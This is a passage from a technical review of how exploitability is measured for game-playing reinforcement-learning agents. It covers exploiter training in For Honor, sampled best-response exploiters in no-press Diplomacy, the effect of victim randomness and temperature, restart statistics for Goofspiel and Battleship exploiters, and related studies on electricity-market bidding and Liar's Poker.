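| Tic-tac-toe | Perfect player | 30 minutes | Faster than the standard exploiter |
| Connect 4 | Program searching three moves ahead | 12 hours | Faster than the standard exploiter |
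| Atari Boxing | Trained agent | 3 hours | Faster than the standard exploiter, slower than a reward for each hit |

Only For Honor was tested with a full league. Each exploiter started from random weights and trained against a frozen main agent until it won 85% of its duels. In each of three 24-hour runs, the new exploiter reached this level 11 times. Exploiters rewarded for landing hits or penalized for taking them reached it 9 times in their best runs, and standard exploiters reached it fewer times. In a 100-hour test, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters and the standard method produced 13.

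Both methods therefore slowed greatly as the main agents improved, and the advantage over 100 hours was about 23%. The count also depends on the main agent, because a new attack starts only after the main agent learns to beat the whole pool.

Bairamian and colleagues then played the best main agent from each league against the others over 1,000 duels per pair. The agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the one trained with standard exploiters, and 66% and 70% against the main agents from the leagues that rewarded landing hits and penalized taking them. Because these duels were between main agents, they don't directly compare how well the exploiters do against a common victim.

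The 80% result shows that the main agent from the standard league had an exploitability of at least 30 percentage points, but not how exploitable the winner was. A larger number of successful exploiters also doesn't always produce a better main agent. The league with a penalty for taking hits produced more of them than the standard league in its best run, but its main agent won only 33% of duels against the standard league's.

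### When the victim's estimate is wrong

Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the victim's estimates will almost never be accurate against a new exploiter. The victim learned them against other opponents and cannot adjust them while frozen. They warn that a large α could make the exploiter focus too much on these estimates. They also note that the new reward may change which policy is best.

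An inaccurate estimate can still be useful if it drops as soon as the victim makes a bad move, because the exploiter then gets an early reward for causing the mistake. But if the estimate stays high until the game is nearly over, as KataGo's did when it was about to lose a ring of stones, the reward penalizes the exploiter throughout the attack.

In a game with results of 1 and −1, α = 0.01 and no discount, a trap could always win while the victim's estimate stays at 0.98 for the 150 moves before the last one. The exploiter's total reward would be 1 − 150 × 0.01 × 0.98 = −0.47. If ordinary play wins half the games and the victim's estimate averages zero, the exploiter's average total reward is zero, so training would favour ordinary play over the trap. The adjustment that keeps the extra rewards below zero doesn't change this if the games are equally long.

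The experiments don't test estimates that confidently favour the wrong side. The tic-tac-toe estimates were perfect. In Connect 4, the victim's search looked only three moves ahead, which was too short to judge most positions. An exploiter that relied entirely on the victim's estimates lost most of its games, though adding a small amount of the same signal to the ordinary reward still helped. But estimates that give no information beyond three moves are less harmful than confidently wrong ones.

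The learned estimates in Boxing and For Honor probably contained some confident errors. However, the For Honor test stopped counting once an exploiter won 85% of its duels, so it measured how quickly the method found one good exploit and could not show whether the exploiter had avoided a better one. The main agent from that league was strong, which suggests that the exploiters were useful overall, but any weakness they all avoided would have remained in the main agent.

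A direct test would be to train both kinds of exploiter for a long time against a victim with a known blind spot, such as the KataGo network that lost to ring attacks, and compare their final win rates. If the standard exploiter consistently found the ring attack over several runs and the new one didn't, the victim's estimates would be the likely reason.

The estimates can also help without changing which policy is best. Casper and colleagues gave them to their football exploiters as an input, so an exploiter could learn when to ignore them. Another option is to reward only the change in the victim's estimate. With V_v(s) as the victim's estimate for state s, and zero at the end of the game, the extra reward would be

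α[V_v(s) − γV_v(s′)]

With later rewards discounted as usual, these terms cancel over a whole game except for αV_v at the starting state, which the exploiter cannot affect. So the trap in the example would keep its full advantage over ordinary play. Wrong estimates could still delay discovery of the trap, because the exploiter would get no early reward for building it.

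## Diplomacy agents and the effect of random play

Random play by the victim can lower an exploiter's score either by making the victim harder to exploit or by making a weakness harder to find during training. Both can happen in Diplomacy, a board game in which players write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once.

### When random play protects the victim

A rock-paper-scissors player who always makes the same throw can be exploited, but one who chooses among the three throws at random with equal probability cannot. Fixed play is also exploitable in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three fields and whoever puts more coins on a field wins it. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues point out in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) that every fixed division loses to one that takes two coins from one field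 and adds one to each of the others. For example, 5, 3 and 2 coins beat 7, 2 and 1 by winning the last two fields.

More generally, suppose the victim picks strategy vᵢ with probability qᵢ before each game, and the exploiter doesn't know which one it picked. Then

max Σ qᵢ u(e, vᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ max u(e, vᵢ)

where each maximum is over exploiters e. On the left, one exploiter has to face every strategy, while on the right each strategy faces its own best response. The mixture is therefore never more exploitable than its strategies are on average. It can still be more exploitable than the best of them, so adding bad moves at random can do harm.

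Perfect play in chess and Go doesn't need randomness, because the players take turns and nothing is hidden. *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?* (2019) proves this for two-player zero-sum games of that kind. Games with hidden information can require randomness, but the benefit may be small. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) reports that players who never randomized could secure at least 98.26% of the game's value in the no-limit hold'em endgames tested.

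### An exploit that needs five errors

Suppose an exploit works only if the victim makes five particular errors. If the victim makes each one with probability 0.9, an exploiter with a fixed plan succeeds in 59% of games (0.9⁵). If the probability is 0.5, it succeeds in only 3% (0.5⁵).

An exploiter that responds to what the victim did can keep more of the exploit's value. Suppose a failed attempt only uses up time, and each game has room for ten attempts. The adaptive exploiter repeats each step until the victim makes the error, so it gets the five errors it needs whenever the victim errs at least five times in ten.

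| Exploiter | Error probability 0.9 | Error probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 59% | 3% |
| Adaptive, ten attempts | Over 99.9% | 62% |

The randomness gives the victim some protection, because even the adaptive exploiter's success rate falls by 38 percentage points, to 62%. But testing only the fixed plan against the second victim would miss 59 of those 62 points.

Training may never reach the adaptive policy. If an untrained exploiter makes the right move in one attempt out of twenty, it completes the exploit by luck about once in 26,000 games against the first victim and once in 450,000 against the second. There may also be an ordinary way of playing that wins 10% of games. Against the first victim, the fixed plan wins far more often than that, so the exploiter would adopt it and could then learn to repeat failed steps. Against the second, the plan wins only 3% of games, so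 the exploiter would drop it before learning the repeats that would raise the win rate to 62%.

Atari video games show a similar difference between fixed and adaptive play. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) made the games random by repeating the player's previous action 25% of the time, then retrained each learner. In the game Asterix, a program that searches for a good sequence of actions and memorizes it dropped from 6,909 points to 308. A neural network that chose its actions from the current screen dropped only from 3,501 to 3,123. *Dopamine* (2018) also reports that such networks can still learn with this kind of randomness, though it usually lowers their scores. These experiments are only a rough parallel to a random victim, because the randomness affected the player's own actions.

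### Exploitability with seven players

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, every unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit's move. Anthony and colleagues studied the version without negotiation, called no-press. A win scored one point, and if a game ran out of time, the surviving players shared the point equally.

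The exploiter takes one seat, and copies of the victim take the other six. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, define exploitability as the average gain from switching one player to a best response. If all seven players use the same policy, their average score is 1/7, so exploitability is

(average score of a best response over the seven seats) − 1/7

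An exploiter that averages 40% therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability of about 26 percentage points. But with more than two players, low exploitability doesn't guarantee good play. Anthony and colleagues note that six weak agents could follow moves fixed in advance and unite against anyone who deviates. A single exploiter would gain little against them, however badly they played otherwise.

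### How the exploiters choose a move

Anthony and colleagues used a method called Sampled Best Response. On each turn, the exploiter works as follows:

1. Sample one set of orders for all the opponents from the victim's policy. Repeat this to get B sets.
2. Sample possible orders for the exploiter's own units from a separate candidate policy.
3. Combine each candidate with each of the B sets, and work out the position that would result.
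4. Use a value network to predict the exploiter's final score from each position, and average the predictions for each candidate.
5. Play the candidate with the highest average.

This is only partly a trained exploiter. Its networks learned from human games or from earlier reinforcement learning, but it doesn't learn from playing against the victim. It adapts within a game because it recalculates every turn from the current position. However, it plans only one turn ahead and relies on the value network for everything after that. It will probably reject a trap that takes five turns to work unless the value network already rates the intermediate positions highly.

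An exploiter that samples too few of the victim's moves can miss a weakness. Suppose a victim defends the left of two provinces 75% of the time and the right one otherwise, and an attack succeeds if it hits the undefended province. An exploiter that always attacks the right succeeds 75% of the time. One that samples a single move and responds to it attacks the right only 75% of the time, so its success rate is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Against a victim that always defended the left, both exploiters would succeed every time. The victim's randomness therefore lowers the sampling exploiter's success rate by 37.5 points, of which 25 are real protection and 12.5 come from taking only one sample.

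### Few-shot and best-found exploiters

One victim imitated human players. Three others started from this imitation agent and improved by reinforcement learning. IBR repeatedly learned to respond to its own latest version, while FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 responded to an average of their past play.

Anthony and colleagues attacked each victim with two kinds of exploiter. The few-shot exploiter took its candidates from the imitation agent and its value network from a separate reinforcement-learning run. It used the victim only to sample a few sets of orders, which makes scores easier to compare across victims. The best-found exploiter was the strongest combination they tried. For the three reinforcement-learned victims, it drew candidates from both the victim and the imitation agent and used the victim's own value network.

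The table gives the exploiter's margin over an equal share, in percentage points, at the level of randomness where each victim looked most exploitable.

| Victim | Exploiter | 1 sampled set | 2 sampled sets | 4 sampled sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | Few-shot | 0.8 | 6.3 | 12.9 |
| FPPI-1 | Few-shot | 10.7 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| FPPI-2 | Few-shot | 2.1 | 6.6 | 14.0 |
| IBR | Best-found | 16.0 | 25.1 | 34.1 |
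| FPPI-1 | Best-found | 17.7 | 31.9 | 36.4 |
| FPPI-2 | Best-found | 22.3 | 33.8 | 41.1 |

Every lower bound was still rising at four samples, so more samples would probably have revealed more weakness. The agents' ranking also depends on the exploiter. With four samples, FPPI-2 looks much safer than FPPI-1 against the few-shot exploiter but somewhat less safe against the best one found.

An agent's apparent advantage can disappear when its exploiter uses more samples. During training, each network learned to copy a stronger agent that ran Sampled Best Response before every move. The agent that FPPI-1 copied looked about six points less exploitable than the network when the best-found exploiter used two samples (25.7 against 31.9), but not when it used four (37.3 against 36.4). The agent that IBR copied kept its advantage with four samples (18.7 against 34.1), so its lower score is better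 evidence that it is harder to exploit.

### A value network that expected human games

The best exploiter that Anthony and colleagues found for the imitation agent used a different value network. They found that their network trained on human games made wrong predictions for games played by the imitation agent, which led to weak exploits, so they replaced it with one from a reinforcement-learning run.

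Their matches between agents suggest how much this mattered. A search agent that used the human-trained value network scored 15.8% against six copies of the imitation agent, barely above an equal share of 14.3%, even though it correctly assumed that they would play like the imitation agent. A search agent built from IBR's networks scored 28.4% against the same opponents, although it assumed that they would play like IBR. IBR's network scored 25.8% without search. Better networks therefore raised scores more than an accurate model of the opponents' next moves did.

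The imitation agent copies human moves, but its games can develop differently from human games. For example, it sometimes ordered all its units to hold for many turns in a row, which Anthony and colleagues suspect it learned from people who had abandoned their games. They also warn that even the replacement value network may have suited the imitation agent less well than the other victims' own value networks suited those victims. The imitation agent may therefore be easier to exploit than it appears.

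An exploiter can still be strong with a value network trained on human games if its search first simulates a few turns of the victim's play. Gray and colleagues built a one-turn exploiter that simulated two or three rounds of movement with the victim's own policy, then used a human-trained value network to evaluate the resulting position. It scored 69.3% against their imitation agent. This result is not directly comparable with those of Anthony and colleagues, who used different agents and different rules for scoring draws. The simulated turns probably helped by revealing some of the victim's mistakes before the value network evaluated the position.

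### How much of the dip at 0.5 is real?

A setting called the temperature controls how random these policies are. If p(a) is the probability of action a at temperature 1, then at temperature t the probability is proportional to

p(a)^(1/t)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how a policy of this type approaches uniformly random play at very high temperatures and almost always chooses its most probable action at very low ones. For example, two actions with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have probabilities of 69% and 31% at 0.5, and 98% and 2% at 0.1.

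All the networks that Anthony and colleagues tested had their lowest measured exploitability at a temperature of 0.5. They suggest that this temperature strikes a balance, because lower temperatures make the networks choose better moves but also make them easier to predict.

The rise in exploitability at temperatures above 0.5 is probably real. More randomness should make a weakness harder to find, yet the exploiters did better, presumably because the victims made more bad moves. The fall from low temperatures to 0.5 is harder to interpret, because either real protection or poor sampling would lower the score. If the exploiters miss more as the temperature rises, the true minimum is at 0.5 or below, and the victims at 0.5 are more exploitable than they look.

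Poker provides evidence that a dip like this can be real. In *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) made two limit hold'em programs less random by removing every action whose probability was below a threshold. They measured the effect with exact best responses, so no weakness could go unnoticed. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

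| Actions removed | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 463.6 | 235.2 |
| Below 5% | 326.1 | 243.7 |
| Below 15% | 318.5 | 258.5 |
| Below 25% | 335.0 | 277.8 |
| All but the most probable | 349.9 | 437.2 |

GS6 was least exploitable at an intermediate level of randomness, while Hyperborean became steadily more exploitable as its play became more predictable. Ganzfried and colleagues think that some of GS6's rare actions were errors from solving a simplified version of poker, so removing them helped until the program's bets began to reveal its cards. Hyperborean probably came from a more detailed version and had fewer such errors.

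Randomness can also provide real protection in Diplomacy itself. Gray and colleagues' main agent, SearchBot, runs a search that depends on a random seed. An opponent who doesn't know the seed faces roughly the average of the policies that different seeds produce. Gray and colleagues calculated SearchBot's exploitability in single-turn games with a limited list of actions. For the opening turn, it was 0.0088 for the policy from a single seed and 0.0004 for the average over 1,024 seeds. For the second turn, the corresponding figures were 0.058 and 0.0077.

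Gray and colleagues also trained full exploiters by reinforcement learning, starting each from a copy of the victim. They set their imitation agent's temperature to 0.5 because that made it least exploitable, which agrees with what Anthony and colleagues found. The trained exploiters scored at least 54% against that agent. The one-turn exploiter scored 69.3% against the same agent at 0.1, so the 15-point difference could come from the temperature, the type of exploiter or both. Testing the one-turn exploiter against the agent at 0.5 would help to separate the two effects.

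The 54% probably understates the agent's weakness. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) later used the same type of trained exploiter in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where it won 77.0% of its games against the paper's best agent. Another exploiter, which started from the victim's networks and used a modified version of the victim's training method, won 90.5%. When this second exploiter could improve only its value network and not its move suggestions, it won 65.7%. The measured weakness of the same victim varied by almost 25 points depending on the exploiter, enough to create or hide a dip.

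The suggestions matter because a Diplomacy player can have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in one turn. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Austria has only two actions that would dislodge a key French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. An exploiter that never considers either action would rate the French position as strong at any temperature.

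Few experiments vary only the victim's randomness while keeping the exploiter's method and budget the same. The random poker victims discussed earlier differed from the others in more than their randomness, and KataGo's training settings changed both how well it played and how much it varied its moves. The poker experiment by Ganzfried and colleagues isolates randomness best, but it used exact best responses, so it couldn't show how much a trained exploiter would miss.

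A simple check would be to train one exploiter against the victim at a temperature of 0.1 and another at 0.5, then test both against the victim at 0.5. If the exploiter trained at 0.1 won more, training at 0.5 had missed a weakness that existed at that temperature. Researchers could also use temperature as a curriculum, starting with a predictable victim and gradually making it more random. For Sampled Best Response, they would only need to repeat the temperature tests with many more samples of the victim's orders and see whether the score at 0.5 rises more than the score at 0.1.

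## Repeated training runs and budget checks in hidden-information games

An exploiter trained at one temperature could still score worse than one trained at another because of a bad training run. Holeček and Lisý reduce this risk by training ten exploiters for every score they report. Some of their victims learned with NashDreamer, which builds a model of a game and trains agents partly on games simulated inside that model. Others used the same learning rules without a model.

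Two of their games are too large for exact calculation. In 13-card Goofspiel, both players secretly bid a card for each prize and learn only whether they won, lost or tied. In Battleship, each player hides ships on a five-by-five grid. The measurement has four steps:

1. Freeze the victim.
2. Train ten exploiters in each seat with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each exploiter gets 3,000 updates of 64 games.
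3. Test each exploiter over 100,000 games.
4. Take the highest average in each seat and add the two together.

The sum is twice the exploitability averaged over both seats. Holeček and Lisý trained ten victims with each of five methods and tested three saved versions of each victim, which took 6,000 exploiter runs across the two games. The table gives the results for the final versions, averaged over each method's ten victims. RNaD and MMD are learning rules designed for hidden-information games, and "replay" means that the victim also learned from stored games.

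| Victim's training | Goofspiel, highest of ten | Goofspiel, average of ten | Battleship, highest of ten | Battleship, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD in NashDreamer | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| RNaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| RNaD with replay | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| RNaD in NashDreamer | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

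The published margins, such as ±0.139 for the score of 0.168, measure how much results varied across the ten victims, not across the exploiters of a single victim. The gap between the highest and average scores roughly indicates how much a single victim's exploiters differed. In Battleship, the average was 18% to 25% below the highest. Luck in the test games explains almost none of this gap, because the standard error over 100,000 games is at most 0.003 if results lie between −1 and 1. All ten exploiters had the same type of network, so an average pair of Battleship runs had an optimization shortfall of at least 0.19 to 0.26.

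### Comparing the exploiter with the victim itself

Holeček and Lisý also check that the exploiter earns at least as much as the victim earns against itself. A best response always does, because the exploiter could simply copy the victim's policy. An exploiter that earns less has therefore failed to find a best response.

Checking each seat separately is stricter than checking the sum. Suppose a victim playing itself earns 0.1 in the first seat and −0.1 in the second. Exploiters that earn 0.05 and 0.15 in those seats have a sum of 0.2, which looks like a success, but the first-seat exploiter earned less than a copy of the victim would have.

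The highest of the ten scores always passed the check. When Holeček and Lisý used the average of the ten instead, the check failed for two of the ten Goofspiel victims trained with RNaD in NashDreamer. Someone who trained only one exploiter against either victim could easily have learned nothing about its weakness.

They conclude from the highest scores that 3,000 updates were enough wherever they compare methods. That conclusion is too strong, because the check can miss large failures. For one seat, let B be what a best response earns, S what the victim earns against itself, and X what the exploiter earns. The check fails when X < S, which is equivalent to

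B − X > B − S

The left side is the gain the exploiter missed and the right side is the total gain available, so the check detects a failure only when the shortfall is larger than the victim's whole weakness. A Battleship victim with a true score of 1.2 could receive a measured score of 0.1 and still pass. This may also be why the only failures were against the Goofspiel victims with the lowest scores, where a small shortfall is enough to fail the check.

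Running the same ten exploiters on a game with a known answer would be more informative, because it would show how much of a known weakness they recover. Holeček and Lisý calculated exact scores for three smaller games that could be used for this, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks.

### How many restarts are enough?

If each run finds an exploit with probability p, and the runs are independent, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

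| Chance per run | Chance that ten runs all miss | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Ten failed training runs in a row are weak evidence that no exploit exists. At 95% confidence, they rule out only exploits that each run would have more than about a 26% chance of finding.

Extra runs also add little when they all find versions of the same exploit. If the runs' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. For the Battleship victims trained with MMD, the gap of 0.19 between the highest and average scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.06 per seat. Ten more runs per seat would then raise the total score by about 0.04. The main reason to keep restarting is the chance of finding a rare and much better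 exploit, which would not follow this curve.

Dividing a budget among many runs can also make each run too short. Ten runs of 3,000 updates use as much training as one run of 30,000, but all ten will miss an exploit that takes 5,000 updates to emerge. Some exploits do need long runs. The ring attack on KataGo succeeded only after a long period of poor results.

### When every run fails for the same reason

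The restart calculation assumes that runs fail independently. A new seed changes the starting weights and the random events in training, but the learning algorithm, reward, inputs and budget stay the same. If one of these is the problem, all the runs can fail for the same reason, as the three chess runs may have done.

Suppose a method finds the exploit in 40% of runs against half of all victims and never finds it against the rest. Its average success rate is still 20%, but the chance that all ten runs miss the exploit rises from 11% to about 50%, and more runs cannot bring it below 50%. A second method might have the same success rates but fail against an unrelated half of the victims. Giving each method five runs then lowers the chance of missing the exploit to 29%. The second method adds nothing if it fails against the same victims as the first.

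A learner can fall well short of the best possible profit even against a fixed opponent. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) shows this in a simulated electricity market, where a power generator learns to bid against one rival whose bids never change. The rival offers electricity at only ten prices, so the researchers can calculate the best possible profit by checking each one.

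The generator offers its electricity in ten blocks at prices that must not decrease from one block to the next. Its network produces raw numbers that may break this rule, and the program converts them into a valid bid. Xu and colleagues trained PPO with four conversions:

| Conversion | Average shortfall in profit near the end of training |
|---|---|
| Sort the prices | 31% |
| Raise any price that is lower than the one before | 32% |
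| Move to the nearest valid set of prices | 33% |
| Build each price by adding a positive amount to the last | 3% |

Sorting causes trouble because the network can output ten different prices in any of about 3.6 million orders and still produce the same bid. PPO adjusts the probability of the order that the network produced, although that order had no effect on the profit. A new seed would not remove this problem. However, some of the difference may be a representation gap, because the fourth conversion also let the generator choose the size of each block.

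The three poor learners increased their profits quickly and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues tried four learning algorithms with the fourth conversion, and all of them finished within about 6% of the best profit. They ran only PPO with the other three conversions, so it is unclear whether a different algorithm would have overcome the problem.

An exploiter can also share a flaw with its victim. In a larger market, Xu and colleagues froze all the generators except one and retrained that one with the same algorithm and conversion. The largest gain was 1.27%, and the average was about 0.20%. If they had used sorting as the conversion throughout, both the original generator and its exploiter could have stopped far below the best profit, and the market would have looked almost unexploitable. Testing the method first against a known optimum makes this less likely, but the larger market has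 power-line limits that the test lacked.

### Three kinds of exploiter

Instead of repeating one algorithm, Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, used three. They train a policy that up to 10,000 agents share, then measure how much one agent could gain by changing its behaviour while the others stay fixed. Their exploiters are:

- REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method
- PPO
- a greedy policy that chooses the action with the highest estimated future reward.

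Li and colleagues train each exploiter for 50,000 games and keep the highest score over 1,000 test games. They also confirm that the last 50 rounds of training changed each score by less than 1%. But a learner's score can level off long before it reaches the best policy, as happened in the electricity market.

Only one of their three games, Battle, is a contest with hidden information. Two teams fight on a grid, and each agent sees only the area around it. PPO and the greedy policy each reached at least 94% of REINFORCE's value in Battle and at least 97% in the other two games.

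This agreement may be weaker than it looks. If "value" means the exploiter's total reward, two exploiters can have similar values even when one gained much more over the original policy. Suppose the original policy earns 100 and the REINFORCE exploiter earns 105. Another exploiter that reaches 95% of REINFORCE's value earns 99.75, so it hasn't improved on the original policy at all. Comparing gains instead of total rewards would avoid this problem.

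The three methods also share weaknesses. Two are policy-gradient methods, which struggle when rewards are rare. The greedy policy looks only one action ahead and relies on its reward estimates for everything after that. All three could fail to find a plan that loses reward for many steps before gaining any. Even so, they are more likely than three PPO runs to fail in different ways.

In Battle with 10,000 agents, the measured exploitability was below 0.05 after scaling, but the gain could still have been more than 5% of what an agent could earn. Li and colleagues scale the gain by dividing it by r × H/(1 − γ), where r is the largest reward for one step, H is the number of steps planned ahead, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, for example, this divisor is 100 times the most an agent could earn in H steps.

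### Did Solly improve, or did its exploiters fail?

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Solly's developers trained exploiters against their agent in a three-player version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. Each exploiter was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of every available action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It trained for a million steps against two frozen copies of Solly.

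The exploiters' reward fell from about 1.0 to 0.25 per round, which is too large a drop to be noise, because each score averages ten tests of 1,000 rounds and has a standard error of at most 0.02. Much of the fall probably reflects real improvement in Solly, whose first version had trained for only 10,000 steps. The finished agent was also competitive with experienced Wall Street players, winning an average of 0.17 units per hand over 100 three-player hands, with a standard error of 0.15. But those players did not face the early version, so these games can't show how much Solly improved.

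A comparison with self-play shows that the later versions still have a weakness. Winnings and losses add up to zero, so a copy of Solly playing two other copies would average zero over the three seats. The exploiters' 0.25 is therefore a real gain, but a best response might earn much more.

Solly's developers also tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large. It did no better, and they concluded that network size was not the limit. This makes a representation gap less likely, but both exploiters used the same algorithm and could have got stuck in the same way. The developers also say they needed an unusually high learning rate to keep training from stalling. Settings that prevent stalling against an early version of Solly may not prevent it against a later one.

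Longer runs and a PPO exploiter against the later versions would help show how much of the fall came from exploiters failing. The two-player game might also be small enough to compute an exact best response, since it has only 18 possible bids (one to six of each digit). The deep Q-network exploiter won about 0.12 units per hand in that game.

Language models offer another way to look for weaknesses in Solly. When Solly's developers showed them the probabilities Solly would give to each move, some of the models beat Solly in the two-player game. Each match lasted only 200 rounds, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 units per round. Longer matches could show whether any of the models gained more against Solly than the trained exploiter did.

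### Is a best response easier to find than an equilibrium?

Holeček and Lisý kept their exploiter runs short because they consider a best response much easier to find than an equilibrium, and Solly's developers chose a small network for a similar reason. A fixed victim does give the exploiter an unchanging target, whereas two agents that learn against each other can keep undoing each other's progress.

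But an agent learning by self-play always faces an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games from the beginning, while an exploiter that starts from random weights faces a trained victim immediately. This advantage of self-play matters less in Goofspiel and Battleship, where luck gives a beginner some wins, than in chess.

The two KataGo exploits also took very different amounts of training, so a budget of a tenth of the victim's training steps could be far too much or far too little.

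Holeček and Lisý's exploiters may also settle on a strategy too early. The researchers trained them with the same PPO code as the MMD victims but removed the bonus that encourages varied actions. A permanent bonus would make the finished exploiter play too randomly, but one that faded out during training could help it explore early on.

Training some exploiters for 30,000 updates instead of 3,000 would test whether the shorter budget is enough. The Goofspiel victims trained with RNaD in NashDreamer would be good candidates because they had the lowest exploitability scores but did no better than the other agents in direct matches. If longer training raised their scores much more than the others', part of their apparent advantage came from the short budget, because exploiters needed more training to learn to exploit them.
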